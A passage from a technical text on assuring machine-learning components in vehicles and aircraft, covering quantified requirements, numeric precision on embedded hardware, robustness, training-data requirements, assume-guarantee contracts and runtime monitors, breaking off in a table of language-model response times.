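A detector can meet its recall target on an office computer, with clear images, and still fail in rain or answer too late for the vehicle to react. Engineers deal with these problems through non-functional requirements, which limit how a component does its job. Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022), in *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, recommend stating such requirements as numbers with tolerances. For the minibus's cyclist detector they could look like this, with invented figures:

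| Property | What testers measure | Sample requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Recall in each declared condition | At least 95% of cyclists within 10 metres in dry weather, in rain, in darkness, and in rain and darkness together |
| Latency | Longest time from image to answer on the bus's own computer | At most 100 milliseconds with 20 people in view |
| Calibration | Gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers | Overconfidence of at most 2 percentage points in any confidence band |
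| Memory and computing | Peak memory and processor load | At most 64 megabytes and 60% of one processor core |
| Same behaviour on the target hardware | Largest difference in output between the trained and the installed model | At most 0.001 in any confidence score |

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) always requires performance and robustness. It counts other qualities as safety requirements only where they affect safety. Calibration, for example, is a safety requirement on the bus only if another part of the door system acts on the component's stated confidence.

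### Time, confidence and memory

The No Entry sign detector in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* has about 1.22 seconds to process 12 images, and a time limit for the component can be derived from this. If the images are 0.1 seconds apart, the camera takes the last one 1.1 seconds after the first. If the deciding detection is in the last image, the component has about 0.12 seconds left to process it, count the votes and raise the alert. None of Pai's ten requirements limits this time.

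The limit has to apply to the slowest response, because an average can hide long delays. If a component usually responds in 50 milliseconds but occasionally takes half a second, the aircraft sometimes travels nearly 8 metres before the crew hears anything. Hawkins and colleagues point out that real-time targets depend on the hardware, so developers have to test the integrated component, not just the model. They add that computing power may limit how many objects a component can track, which is why the sample requirement for the bus includes a crowded kerb.

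To check calibration, testers sort the outputs into bands by confidence and compare each band's average confidence with its share of correct answers. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, the average of these gaps weighted by the number of outputs in each band. It can be small even when one band is dangerously miscalibrated. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 outputs are perfectly calibrated, while the other 100 have a stated confidence of 95% but are right only 45% of the time. The expected calibration error is 0.005, but a door controller that relied on those 100 outputs would be wrong 55 times. Limiting the gap in every band avoids this problem, but each band needs more than about 1,000 outputs before a gap of two percentage points is meaningful.

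Memory limits are easier to check. A model with 20 million weights takes up 80 megabytes at four bytes per weight, which is over the limit in the table. At two bytes per weight it takes up 40 megabytes, plus working memory for the current image. But rounding the weights to two bytes changes the model, so the developers need a reason to believe their earlier test results still hold.

### Giving the same answers on the vehicle's computer

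Even without deliberate rounding, a model can give slightly different answers on different computers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first and then adds 100, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A neural network performs millions of such additions, and their order depends on the software and the processor.

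Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, distinguish four levels at which a developer can specify the calculation:

- Level 0 gives only the mathematical formulas.
- Level 1 adds the number formats and what happens when a result is too large for its format.
- Level 2 fixes the order of every operation and the approximations for functions such as exponentials.
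- Level 3 assigns the operations to particular hardware, so that the installed model matches the trained one bit for bit.

An exact match between the trained and installed models would be sufficient, but it would take a lot of work because the developers would have to reproduce the behaviour of the whole training software on a small certified computer. Valot and colleagues propose a weaker condition, semantics preservation, which requires the installed model to meet every performance limit that the trained model met.

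To show that the installed model meets its limits, the designers make the trained model beat each limit by some margin. They then calculate how far the installed model's outputs may differ from the trained model's without breaching the limit. For example, one of their models estimates a helicopter's weight with a mean absolute error of 0.053, against a limit of 0.07. If no output changes by more than 0.017, the mean absolute error cannot exceed 0.07. The designers repeat this calculation for each metric and use the smallest allowed difference. They can then test the installed model just by comparing its outputs with the trained model's, without knowing the helicopters' true weights.

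They tried this on the weight estimator, with 4,288 test samples, and on a model of the loads on a helicopter, with 2,000. These are the largest differences they found:

| Number format | Weight estimator (limit 0.008) | Load model (limit 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on an embedded processor | 0.0000007, pass | 0.0000007, pass |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003, pass | 0.002, pass |
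| BF16, a 16-bit format with less precision | 0.02, fail | 0.01, fail |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004, pass | 0.002, pass |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002, pass | 0.01, fail |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02, fail | 0.03, fail |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03, fail | 0.1, fail |

Two of the verdicts on the load model do not fit the published numbers, since a difference of 0.01 is below the limit of 0.015. The limits also look too generous. For both the load model and the weight estimator, the tightest limit comes from R², the share of the variation in the true values that the model explains. The formula for R² is valid if the differences between the two models being compared are unrelated to the trained model's own errors. In the worst case, every difference moves an answer further from the truth, and the permitted difference falls to about 0.003 for both the load model and the weight estimator. With that limit,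 the two verdicts would be right and the 16-bit floating-point weight estimator would be borderline. The 32-bit versions would still pass by a factor of several thousand, so the main result would still hold.

Only the 32-bit versions ran on the embedded processor. Valot and colleagues tested the shorter formats on an ordinary server. They acknowledge that a test set cannot rule out an input that produces a larger difference, and suggest a formal proof or a bound on the probability as future work.

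Classifiers need more care, because a tiny change can switch the answer when two classes have almost equal scores. Valot and colleagues suggest adding errors of various sizes to the scores and recording how far accuracy falls.

### Where robustness belongs

Engineers disagree about whether robustness needs a requirement of its own. Hawkins and colleagues separate it from performance, which they define as a measured quantity such as accuracy. They define robustness as the ability to perform well on inputs that differ from the training data but resemble them. The differences can come from changes in the environment, such as a flooded road, or in the system, such as a failing sensor. In their pedestrian example, a performance requirement is to detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, and a robustness requirement is to recognise a person in any pose.

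In the lane-centring case, Shahbeigi and colleagues instead repeat the performance requirements for each set of conditions. Another robustness example in AMLAS does much the same, requiring the component to "perform as required" across a range of lighting. A separate robustness heading is still a useful prompt, because a list of road and weather conditions may not lead anyone to think of dead pixels or a camera that has slipped in its mount.

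Pai objects to the separation itself. If a model fails on a slightly unusual input, then in Pai's view the developers defined the operating domain or its distribution badly. DO-178C treats poor robustness in conventional software in a similar way, as a gap in the requirements. Pai would therefore include abnormal inputs in the domain and divide one generalisation error R into two parts:

R = R(robustness) + R(other unseen inputs)

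Pai leaves the details to future work, and the sign detector shows why they matter. The permitted error is 0.124 per image. Suppose fog appears in 1% of images and the detector misses every sign in fog. Fog then contributes only 0.01 of the permitted 0.124, yet a crew taxiing on a foggy morning gets no warnings. The limit on missed signs is far stricter, at 2 × 10⁻⁴. Random misses account for about 5 × 10⁻⁵ of that, so the detector may miss every sign in a condition only if that condition affects fewer than about 1.5 approaches in 10,000. Pai's division therefore has to apply to missed signs to offer any protection.

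Separate limits for each condition would expose the failure in fog. But each condition would need its own test set, and at Pai's sample size ten conditions would take more than 260,000 independent samples. A sensible compromise is to set a separate limit for every condition that can last a whole journey, such as fog or darkness, and one limit on the weighted error across the rest.

### Using human vision as the standard

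*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) uses human decisions to set how much fog or frost a component should tolerate, which none of these positions settles. If a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the component's decision either.

Comparing very different changes to an image requires a common scale. One approach uses an existing measure of image quality that gives 1 when an altered image is as good as the original and 0 when the useful information is gone. It defines "visual change" as 1 minus this score, or as 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image.

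About 2,000 people then looked at images for 0.2 seconds each and answered whether they showed a car. The experiment covered eight kinds of change, including frost, blur and noise, with 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each kind and five people judging every image. Hu and colleagues sorted the altered images by visual change and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse than on the originals. That point becomes the limit in two kinds of requirement:

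- Correctness-preservation: over all changes up to the limit, the model's accuracy must be at least as high as on the originals. For frost, the limit is 0.84.
- Prediction-preservation: the model must keep its original answer at least as often as it does when the change is barely visible. For frost, the limit is 0.91.

The second kind needs no labels, so developers can check it on any images they have. It can also detect when some of a model's wrong answers become right and as many right answers become wrong, which leaves its accuracy unchanged.

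Hu and colleagues tested 13 leading models of the time, and none satisfied the requirements with 95% confidence. Some failures were large, such as a fall in accuracy from 0.995 to 0.941 with frost for a model that worked on small, low-resolution images. Others were tiny, such as a fall from 0.997 to 0.995, and the test may have been too strict for these. With noise, the common model ResNet50 lost 0.0045, and the rule then added 0.010 for statistical uncertainty. This allowance meant that a model had to be about one percentage point better on noisy images than on clean ones to pass. ResNet50 already scored 0.9953 on clean images, so even a perfect score on noisy ones would have failed.

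Basing limits on human eyesight gives engineers a reason for each limit, which most robustness requirements lack. They still need an absolute target, because a detector that finds only half the cars in both clear and frosty images would pass. A glimpse of 0.2 seconds is also a poor model of a driver who watches a sign approach for several seconds. The limits apply only to images similar to those used to set them, and for frost the correctness limit fell from 0.84 to 0.61 on the low-resolution set. Human eyesight may also be the wrong standard in conditions where people see badly, such as thick fog, because a car that misses a pedestrian is no safer if a driver would have missed them too.

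### Training data as a detailed specification

In conventional avionics software, high-level requirements specify what a program must do, and low-level requirements specify how, often in pseudo-code. Nobody writes low-level requirements for a trained model. Banks and Ashmore (2019), in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, argue that the training data take their place, because the data, the learning algorithm and the network's structure together determine the model's behaviour. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, also treat data as an encoding of the component's specification.

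Banks and Ashmore start from DO-178C's criteria for low-level requirements and derive nine points to check in a training set. Some are familiar, such as being free of bias and large enough, while others are easier to overlook, such as consistency and compatibility with the target computer. This approach is more useful than the National Academies' claim that the data are the specification, because it keeps a written requirement above the data and lets reviewers compare the two.

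Banks and Ashmore give the example of a drone that must work out whether it has landed on rough ground. A network uses readings from accelerometers, a laser altimeter and an airspeed sensor to choose between "in air", "on approach", "landing" and "landed". On a very smooth landing in wet conditions, the accelerometers hardly react and stray reflections can make the altimeter read high. The readings then look like flight although the label is "landing". More examples of the same kind would not resolve this contradiction, and the drone may need another sensor. Banks and Ashmore also want examples in which one sensor fails, such as an altimeter reading of 100 feet while every other sensor indicates a landing. Without such examples, the network has no detailed requirement for these cases.

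Hawkins and colleagues group data requirements under four headings:

- Relevance is how well the data match the intended use. X-ray images for a British hospital system should come from the types of machine that British hospitals use.
- Accuracy is how correct the labels and measurements are. In one medical study, a model's errors fell by 30% after three eye specialists settled disputed labels together instead of by majority vote.
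- Balance is how the samples divide among classes or other important features. A model for predicting kidney failure learned from data in which 93.6% of the patients were men.
- Completeness is how much of the declared operating range the data cover. A car that drives at all hours needs images in sunlight, under cloud, by headlight and under street lamps.

### The stop-sign case: from the car to a single score

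Hawkins's stop-sign example follows one component from a vehicle hazard to a test result. It starts with a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Hawkins gives neither this number nor the number of signs the car is expected to pass, so readers cannot check the three safety requirements (SRs) derived from them. These requirements are the limits, described earlier, on misses (SR1, 95% of frames within 80 metres), false alarms (SR2) and position (SR3, within 1.2 metres).

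The 80-metre distance depends on an unstated speed. A car braking at a comfortable 3 m/s² can stop within that distance from about 49 mph at most, even if it reacts instantly. SR2's 99% limit is ambiguous, but even the sensible reading allows false detections in up to 1% of empty frames. At 30 frames a second, that is up to about 18 frames a minute before later software filters the detections.

The machine-learning requirement MLR1 is the combined threshold that replaces all three, a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. Average precision is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall as the detector's confidence threshold changes. A detection counts as correct if the predicted box overlaps the true one by enough, often by half. These three invented detectors all pass:

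| Detector | Average precision | Safety requirement at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Finds 90% of signs and never reports a false one | 0.90 | Fails SR1, which needs 95% |
| Finds every sign, but one report in ten is false at every threshold | 0.90 | May fail SR2 |
| Finds every sign with no false reports, but draws each box one pixel too narrow | 1.00 | May fail SR3 |

Whether the second detector fails SR2 depends on the number of empty frames in the test. Suppose it makes 100 false reports, each in a different empty frame. The false-detection rate is 10% if the test has 1,000 empty frames, which is ten times the limit, but 0.1% if it has 100,000. The average precision is 0.90 in both cases.

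For the third detector, suppose a stop sign 80 metres away is 19 pixels wide in the image and the car estimates distance from that width. A box 18 pixels wide overlaps the true box by about 95%, but it puts the sign more than 4 metres too far away. Hawkins recognises that overlap must correspond to distance, but proposes showing that a box that fails the overlap test also fails SR3. The safety argument needs the reverse, that any box that fails SR3 also fails the overlap test.

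A developer could also take "mean" as the average over all 43 sign classes in the dataset instead of stop signs alone. A detector that never finds a stop sign can then still score 42/43, or 0.977.

### The stop-sign case: conditions and images

The robustness requirement, MLR2, applies the 0.90 threshold across six conditions. Rain and fog each have four levels, from none to high. Glare is absent or comes from one of three angles. Ambient light is normal, bright or dark. The sign may be fully visible, 10% hidden or 50% hidden, and it may have no damage, minor damage or severe damage. These give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations.

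Five data requirements (DRs) then translate MLR1 and MLR2 into demands on the images:

| Requirement | How Hawkins meets or checks it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| DR1: images represent those from the car's camera | A different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution | The camera's mounting position |
| DR2: only signs found on UK roads | Remove irrelevant signs from images taken in Germany | British signs that German roads lack |
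| DR3: each box contains the whole sign, even if part is hidden | Train the labellers and check random samples | The permitted rate of labelling errors |
| DR4: equal numbers of every sign in the UK regulations | Merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and use fewer speed-limit images | Whether the car may treat all wildlife warnings alike |
| DR5: images of each viable combination of conditions | Add synthetic images where real ones are scarce | The meaning of "viable" |

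DR5 is the hardest requirement to meet. Hawkins wants the conditions to appear for all classes, and combining the 1,728 combinations of conditions with 43 classes gives 74,304 cells. The dataset had about 52,000 images before non-UK signs were removed. Even with no more than one image per cell, at least about 22,300 cells would be empty. A fifth of the images go to internal testing, which leaves about 41,600 for training.

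"Viable" therefore has to exclude many combinations, but Hawkins does not define it. Sun glare in the dark is an obvious candidate for exclusion and would remove 432 combinations, although headlights can also cause glare at night. Excluding sun glare in high fog would remove another 216. The remaining 1,080 combinations still make 46,440 cells, which is more than the number of training images.

Physical impossibility is a good reason to exclude a combination, but rarity or a lack of images is not. A damaged, half-hidden stop sign on a foggy night is unusual, yet a car may well meet one. Covering every pair of conditions instead of every full combination would reduce the task. There are 183 such pairs, or 7,869 if each is covered for all 43 classes. But this could miss fog, obscuration and low light together, Hawkins's example of a particularly challenging combination. A better plan might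 be to cover all pairs for every sign, add the combinations that experts worry about, and require the full set only for signs where a miss could cause a crash.

Checking the German images for foreign signs is also a narrow test of relevance, because it removes unsuitable signs without changing the streets around the others. German signs mostly stand on the right of the road and British ones on the left, so a detector could learn to expect a stop sign on the wrong side.

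There were too few images of heavy rain, so Hawkins adds synthetic ones. Generative AI produces the rain and glare, simple mathematical models produce the fog, and people check random samples of the AI images. Banks and Ashmore warn that generating data from a limited set can amplify its bias. The verification set also contains altered images. A separate team creates that set, but if both teams use the same generator, the detector may do well because it has learned what artificial rain looks like. Even a small set of real heavy-rain images, kept only for verification, would help reveal this.

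### The stop-sign case: training and the haze test

The developers retrain a network that an autonomous truck used so that it works for the car. This saves computing time, and Hawkins considers the two driving scenes similar enough for this. They train many candidates, keep those that meet MLR1 and MLR2 on the internal test data, and choose the one with the best trade-off between misses and false alarms. To make that choice, they need to return to SR1 and SR2.

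Verification concentrates on fog, which is particularly difficult for the car's sensors. The DeepCert method finds how much distortion the model can tolerate before it violates a requirement. The chosen model kept a mean average precision of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

Hawkins says the aim is to show that the detector spots stop signs in fog as well as a competent human driver, and treats this as satisfying MLR2. But MLR2 is a separate standard, which requires a score of 0.90 at every fog level regardless of how well drivers perform. Comparing the detector with drivers would need an experiment like the one by Hu and colleagues, in which people look at the same hazy images.

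The test does not clearly establish whether the model meets MLR2, because Hawkins gives no conversion between the haze scale and the fog levels "low", "medium" and "high". If high fog corresponds to 0.7, the model has not met MLR2. If it corresponds to 0.4, the model has passed for fog alone, but MLR2 also covers fog with rain, darkness or a damaged sign. Distance matters too, because real fog hides a sign at 80 metres much more than one at 10 metres.

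If the component cannot meet the requirement, Hawkins suggests renegotiating it with the vehicle's engineers, for example by allowing the car to operate only up to a certain level of fog. The car would then need to measure fog on the road, using a scale that matches the test's.

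## Stating and checking assumptions

If a car may drive only in light fog, its road-sign detector's test score holds only while the fog stays light. Engineers write conditional promises of this kind as assume-guarantee contracts, a method from software design. A contract pairs assumptions A, about everything outside the component, with a guarantee G about the component's output. For a trained component M, *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* gives this form:

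for every input i: if A(i) holds, then G(i, M(i)) holds

For the minibus's cyclist detector, the assumption A could be that the lens is clean and the bus is stationary, and the guarantee G could be that the detector reports a cyclist whenever one is within 10 metres. No trained detector meets G on every input that satisfies A, so in practice the contract limits the failure rate on those inputs.

### What a contract leaves open

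A contract of the form "if assumption A holds, then guarantee G holds" places no limit on the output when A is false, because in logic the whole statement then counts as true. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) makes this explicit by widening the guarantee to include every possible behaviour outside A. For example, if a detector's contract assumes a clean lens, the detector still satisfies the contract when the lens is muddy and it answers at random.

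Developers can exploit this, knowingly or not, by adding assumptions until the guarantee is easy to meet. Suppose A also requires daylight, dry weather and a single upright cyclist in the middle of the picture, which together occur at 1 stop in 100. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned parts, calculates the probability that "if A, then G" is true. A detector that misses half the cyclists in these conditions would score 99.5%, because the other 99 stops count as successes when A is false. The failure rate in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* counts only inputs that satisfy A, so it would be 50%. That is the better measure, but a detector that did well at the ideal stops could still be useless at the rest, so an assessor also needs to know how often A holds.

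Unrealistic assumptions also cause problems once a system is in service. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland et al., 2021) gives the example of a safety proof that assumes no measurement noise. Real sensors always have some, so a monitor of that assumption would raise an alarm almost constantly. The collision-avoidance domain that assumes perfect GPS and a pilot who reacts in zero seconds has the same weakness.

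McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, require an argument that each assumption in a component's contract follows either from another component's guarantee or from an assumption about the whole system. These arguments can easily become circular. If a lens washer starts only when the cyclist detector reports a blurred image, and the detector's reports are reliable only when the lens is clean, neither component's guarantee can be used to justify the other's assumption.

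### What assumptions are about

| Subject | Example | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Every nearby aircraft broadcasts its position | A glider without the equipment |
| Sensors | The camera lens is clean | Mud from the road |
| Upstream parts | The speech recogniser passes on what the driver said | Road noise |
| Downstream parts | The lane tracker can bridge a gap of 0.94 seconds | A software update that shortens its memory |
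| Users | The driver watches the road | A phone, or sleep |
| Exposure rates | An aircraft passes two No Entry signs per flight | A larger airport |
| Statistical properties | Errors in successive images are independent | The same dirt in all 12 images |
| Similarity of development and operation | Results on synthetic runway images carry over to real ones | Lens distortion that the synthetic images lack |

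Assumptions about exposure rates, or how often something happens, are easy to overlook because a single event rarely shows that the rate was wrong. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a power cut that affected nearly a third of San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check before they cross. They met more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, and a spike in requests created a backlog that delayed some cars on already jammed streets. Waymo had set up these checks early in its deployment and found them effective in smaller outages.

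This can happen suddenly. In an invented example, ten people each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can handle 20 requests a minute. At 15 requests a minute there is hardly any queue. At 60 a minute the queue grows by 40 every minute, and after ten minutes a new request waits 20 minutes, even though each car may be behaving exactly as specified. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre, the blocked streets may also be difficult to clear if remote assistance treats each vehicle as independent.

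In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) include exposure in the contract. Their assumptions are beliefs about how often each situation occurs, such as fog at dawn, and each situation has its own guarantee. They tried this on a detector trained on a large set of driving images. Its recall for people was 0.653 over all 24,650 cases, but in fog at dawn or dusk it found only 5 of 22 people. Their method, which adds a small allowance for scarce data, put recall there at 0.25. They calculate an overall figure by weighting each situation's result by how often it occurs.

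The method depends on knowing which situation the car is in. Herd and colleagues' formula suggests that a faulty weather classifier can make the estimates both wrong and overconfident. If 1% of the clear-day results end up in the fog category, estimated recall there doubles to 0.51. At 10%, it reaches 0.63, and the stated uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.004. Herd and colleagues imitated this fault by moving some clear-day results into the fog category, but concluded that such mistakes blur the estimates without making them overconfident.

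Assumptions about users are probably the hardest to keep true, because a system that works well gives people less reason to pay attention. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports a crash on 13 October 2026 in which a Tesla hit a parked patrol car inside a motorway closure in California. The driver reportedly told investigators he had been asleep with the driver-assistance system on. Investigators had not confirmed that the system was active.

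### A record for one assumption

A sentence such as "the lens is assumed to be clean" gives nobody anything to check or do. A usable record states the condition in measurable terms and names a person who has the means to keep it true. Here is one for the minibus, with invented details:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Wording | Whenever the door may open, dirt covers less than 5% of the kerb camera's view, and the image is at least as sharp as the blurriest image in the test set |
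| Source | The test plan: the developers took every test image through a clean lens |
| Dependent requirements | Recall of at least 95% within 10 metres, in each declared condition |
| Owner | The bus company's maintenance manager |
| Evidence | No violation in 3,000 checks at randomly chosen stops |
| Means of detection | A sharpness check on every image, and a visual inspection each morning |
| Response if violated | The door stays locked until the driver has checked the mirror and opens it by hand; the depot cleans the lens before the next trip and logs the event |

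The entries need to fit together. Finding no violations in 3,000 checks supports a violation rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, because a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce that result only 5% of the time. This holds only if the checks cover the winter, when roads are dirtiest. The response to a failed check has to work without the detector, and quickly enough to keep the door from opening in response to the image that failed. If the company switches to a cheaper lens coating, engineers can use the list of dependent requirements to find the recall figure they have to re-examine.

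### What a broken assumption adds to the risk

Suppose the system analysis has shown that no failure occurs as long as both A and G hold. Every failure then involves either a false assumption or a violated guarantee while the assumption was true:

P(failure) ≤ P(A false) + P(G violated and A true)

With invented figures, let the detector violate its guarantee in 2 × 10⁻⁴ of encounters and let the lens assumption fail once in 1,000.

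| Case | Assumption term | Guarantee term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻³ |
| Detector ten times better | 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.02 × 10⁻³ |
| 90% of violations detected, with a safe response | 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Both improvements | 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

A detector that is ten times better lowers the starting bound by only 15%, while a fairly ordinary dirt monitor lowers it by 75%. A developer who looks only at the detector's test results would spend money on improving the detector instead of on the monitor.

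The bound does not require independence, and with several assumptions the terms are added together. Ten assumptions that each fail once in 10,000 encounters contribute as much as one that fails once in 1,000. The bound is pessimistic because it counts every violation of an assumption as a failure, although a detector will often find the cyclist through a slightly dirty lens. An applicant can claim credit for these detections, but only with test results from outside the declared conditions, which developers often don't collect.

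The bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the monitored case assumes that the monitor detects 90% of violations in time and that the safe response always works. If the driver fails to check the mirror in 1 case in 20, the bound rises to about 3.5 × 10⁻⁴.

### Checking assumptions in service

Some assumptions can be checked before release, for instance by measuring where the factory mounts the camera. Others depend on surroundings that nobody knows yet. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) therefore proposes verifying the guarantee before deployment and monitoring the assumptions afterwards. EASA's concept paper similarly calls for the system to be able to monitor whether its inputs stay within the declared ranges and distribution. Such monitors are one of several kinds of mitigation.

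Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three types:

| Monitor | What it observes | What it cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Quantities that a sensor measures, such as position, speed and altitude | Conditions without a sensor, and errors inside the domain |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Whether an image resembles the training images, for example in brightness or sharpness | Ordinary-looking images that the model gets wrong |
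| Model behaviour | Whether the model's internal values or outputs resemble those of correct answers | Errors that look like correct answers from the inside |

Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, tested the idea in flight. Their drone carried a detector meant to keep an air taxi from landing on people, represented in the test by mannequins. The detector's operational design domain covered altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and camera tilt up to 10 degrees. On 587 labelled images from all flights, its precision was 0.74 and its recall 0.51. On the images inside the domain, precision was 0.96 and recall 0.87.

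The boundary was evidently in a sensible place, but the size of the gain is partly due to the choice of test flights. Several deliberately went far outside the boundary, at 80 metres or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees. Even when every monitored condition is satisfied, the detector has a recall of 0.87, so it still misses about one person in eight.

On the last flight, Torens and colleagues stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. Altitude, speed and angle were normal, so a monitor of operating conditions would not have detected the tape. Brightness, saturation and entropy (a measure of an image's complexity) barely changed, but the quantity of edges fell from at least 0.1 without the tape to at most 0.01 with it. A simple threshold can separate the two cases, but only because someone had chosen to measure edges.

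Dario and colleagues ran all three types of monitor on a runway detector, using 2,212 synthetic images of landing approaches. They counted an image as wrong if the detector missed the runway, reported a false one or placed its box too inaccurately. These percentages follow from their results:

| Monitor | Images rejected | Share of rejected images that were wrong | Wrong images accepted (share of all images) |
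|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 20.5% | 22% | 15.6% |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 19.1% | 21% | 16.1% |
| Model behaviour | 10.6% | 38% | 16.2% |
| All three | 40.8% | 24% | 10.5% |

The three monitors together roughly halve the number of wrong answers that reach the aircraft. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the types complement each other, though they accept that the loss of availability is too great for a safety-critical system. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because the monitors discarded 40.8% of the images, and discarding that many at random would also have cut the accepted errors, from 20.2% to 12.0% of all images. Among the images that the monitors accepted, the share of wrong answers fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. The monitor of model behaviour accounted for most of the improvement over random discarding.

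The monitor of operating conditions is meant to reject images from outside the declared approach path, not to predict errors. The contract guarantees nothing about those images, so the safety argument cannot rely on the detector's answers there, even when they are correct. However, this detector, unlike the drone's, was about as accurate outside the path as inside it, so rejecting a fifth of the images brought little benefit.

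The same experiment shows that a monitor's usefulness depends on what it can measure. The declared domain excluded fog, but the dataset had no weather records, so the monitor checked only the aircraft's position and attitude. When Dario and colleagues added artificial fog, blur and noise to the images, that monitor could not detect the changes. The detector of unfamiliar images was inconsistent. With the lightest noise it rejected 99.8% of images, although the model was right on 68% of them, but with medium frosted-glass blur it accepted 85% of the model's wrong answers.

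Neither type can check a distribution from one input. If 10% of the training images show darkness and the bus moves to a night route, every image still passes, because darkness is inside the domain. Torens and Gupta, in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, include whether operating conditions match the training distribution among the things to check. For the bus, that means counting dark images over days or weeks and comparing their share with that in the training set.

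If each assumption has its own monitor, the monitors' outputs have to be combined. Ruchkin and colleagues use monitors that each output the probability that an assumption holds, and compare ways to merge these probabilities into a single confidence in the safety proof. On a simulated car and an underwater vehicle, the combined monitors predicted safety violations better than the individual ones. Multiplying the probabilities treats the assumptions as independent, so it can overstate confidence even though it looks cautious. For three assumptions at 0.95 each, the product is 0.857. The true probability that all three hold is 0.85 if no two ever fail at the same time, and 0.95 if they always fail together.

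### Late alarms and false alarms

An alarm also has to come early enough to be useful. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a summary by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes a monitor already in use on public roads. Tesla's driver-assistance system relies on cameras alone, and its "degradation detection" function is supposed to detect glare or dust and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA counted nine incidents, one of them fatal. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that a later update might have affected three of the nine.

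NHTSA has not concluded that there is a defect. It upgraded the investigation in March 2026 and was still asking Tesla for data in July, as its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) shows. According to the summary, in some of the crashes the system also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it, so the component and its monitor failed at the same time. This suggests that a monitor that depends on the sensor it supervises is most likely to fail when it is needed, in which case the 90% in the risk bound would be far too optimistic.

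More sensitive thresholds give earlier warnings but more false ones. In the minibus example, suppose there is one dirty-lens violation per 1,000 encounters and the monitor detects 90% of them. If it also raises a false alarm in 2% of normal encounters, there are about 20 false alarms for every real one, and drivers will soon stop looking in the mirror. In an aircraft, a false alarm may mean an abandoned landing, which carries its own risks. Torens and colleagues add that repeated false detections of people could block a landing site as effectively as a deliberate attack.

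The response therefore has to be designed as carefully as the detector. In the drone project, a warning light comes on when the monitor filters out an image, a counter covers the last 30 seconds, and the pilot can always see the camera picture. Torens and colleagues note that ASTM F3269, a standard practice for switching from a complex function to a simpler backup, leaves the choice of thresholds to the designer. They favour several warning levels before the final limit, to give the pilot time to prepare.

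### Parts from a supplier

A company that sells a pedestrian detector to car, bus and tractor makers cannot know where each buyer will mount the camera. ISO 26262 calls such a product a safety element out of context. The supplier assumes a context and develops the detector for it, and the buyer must show that those assumptions hold in the actual vehicle.

McGeorge and Glomsrud's method suits this arrangement because each company can assure its own part without knowing the other's design. The bus maker writes down what the bus needs from any detector, the supplier writes down what this detector guarantees, and a separate short argument shows that the guarantee meets the need. If the bus maker changes supplier, only that argument and the new detector's evidence have to be redone. A replacement fits without further work if its assumptions are no stronger than the old part's and its guarantees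 are no weaker, so a detector with better recall that needs a cleaner lens does not qualify.

This works when the supplier has some idea of how the component will be used, but the developer of a general-purpose language model has almost none. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) separates "upstream" safety work, on the general model, from "downstream" work on a specific system, and emphasises the value of judging risk in the context of use. A car maker that builds on such a model controls neither its training data nor its training, and usually cannot inspect it.

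Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, examined what this means for a car that takes spoken commands. They used Talk2Drive, an open-source program in which a speech recogniser transcribes the driver's words and a language model selects a command for the vehicle. They spoke 30 commands to each of four models, in a test set-up without a moving car:

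| Model | Average response | Longest response | Distance covered in the longest response at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 128 m |
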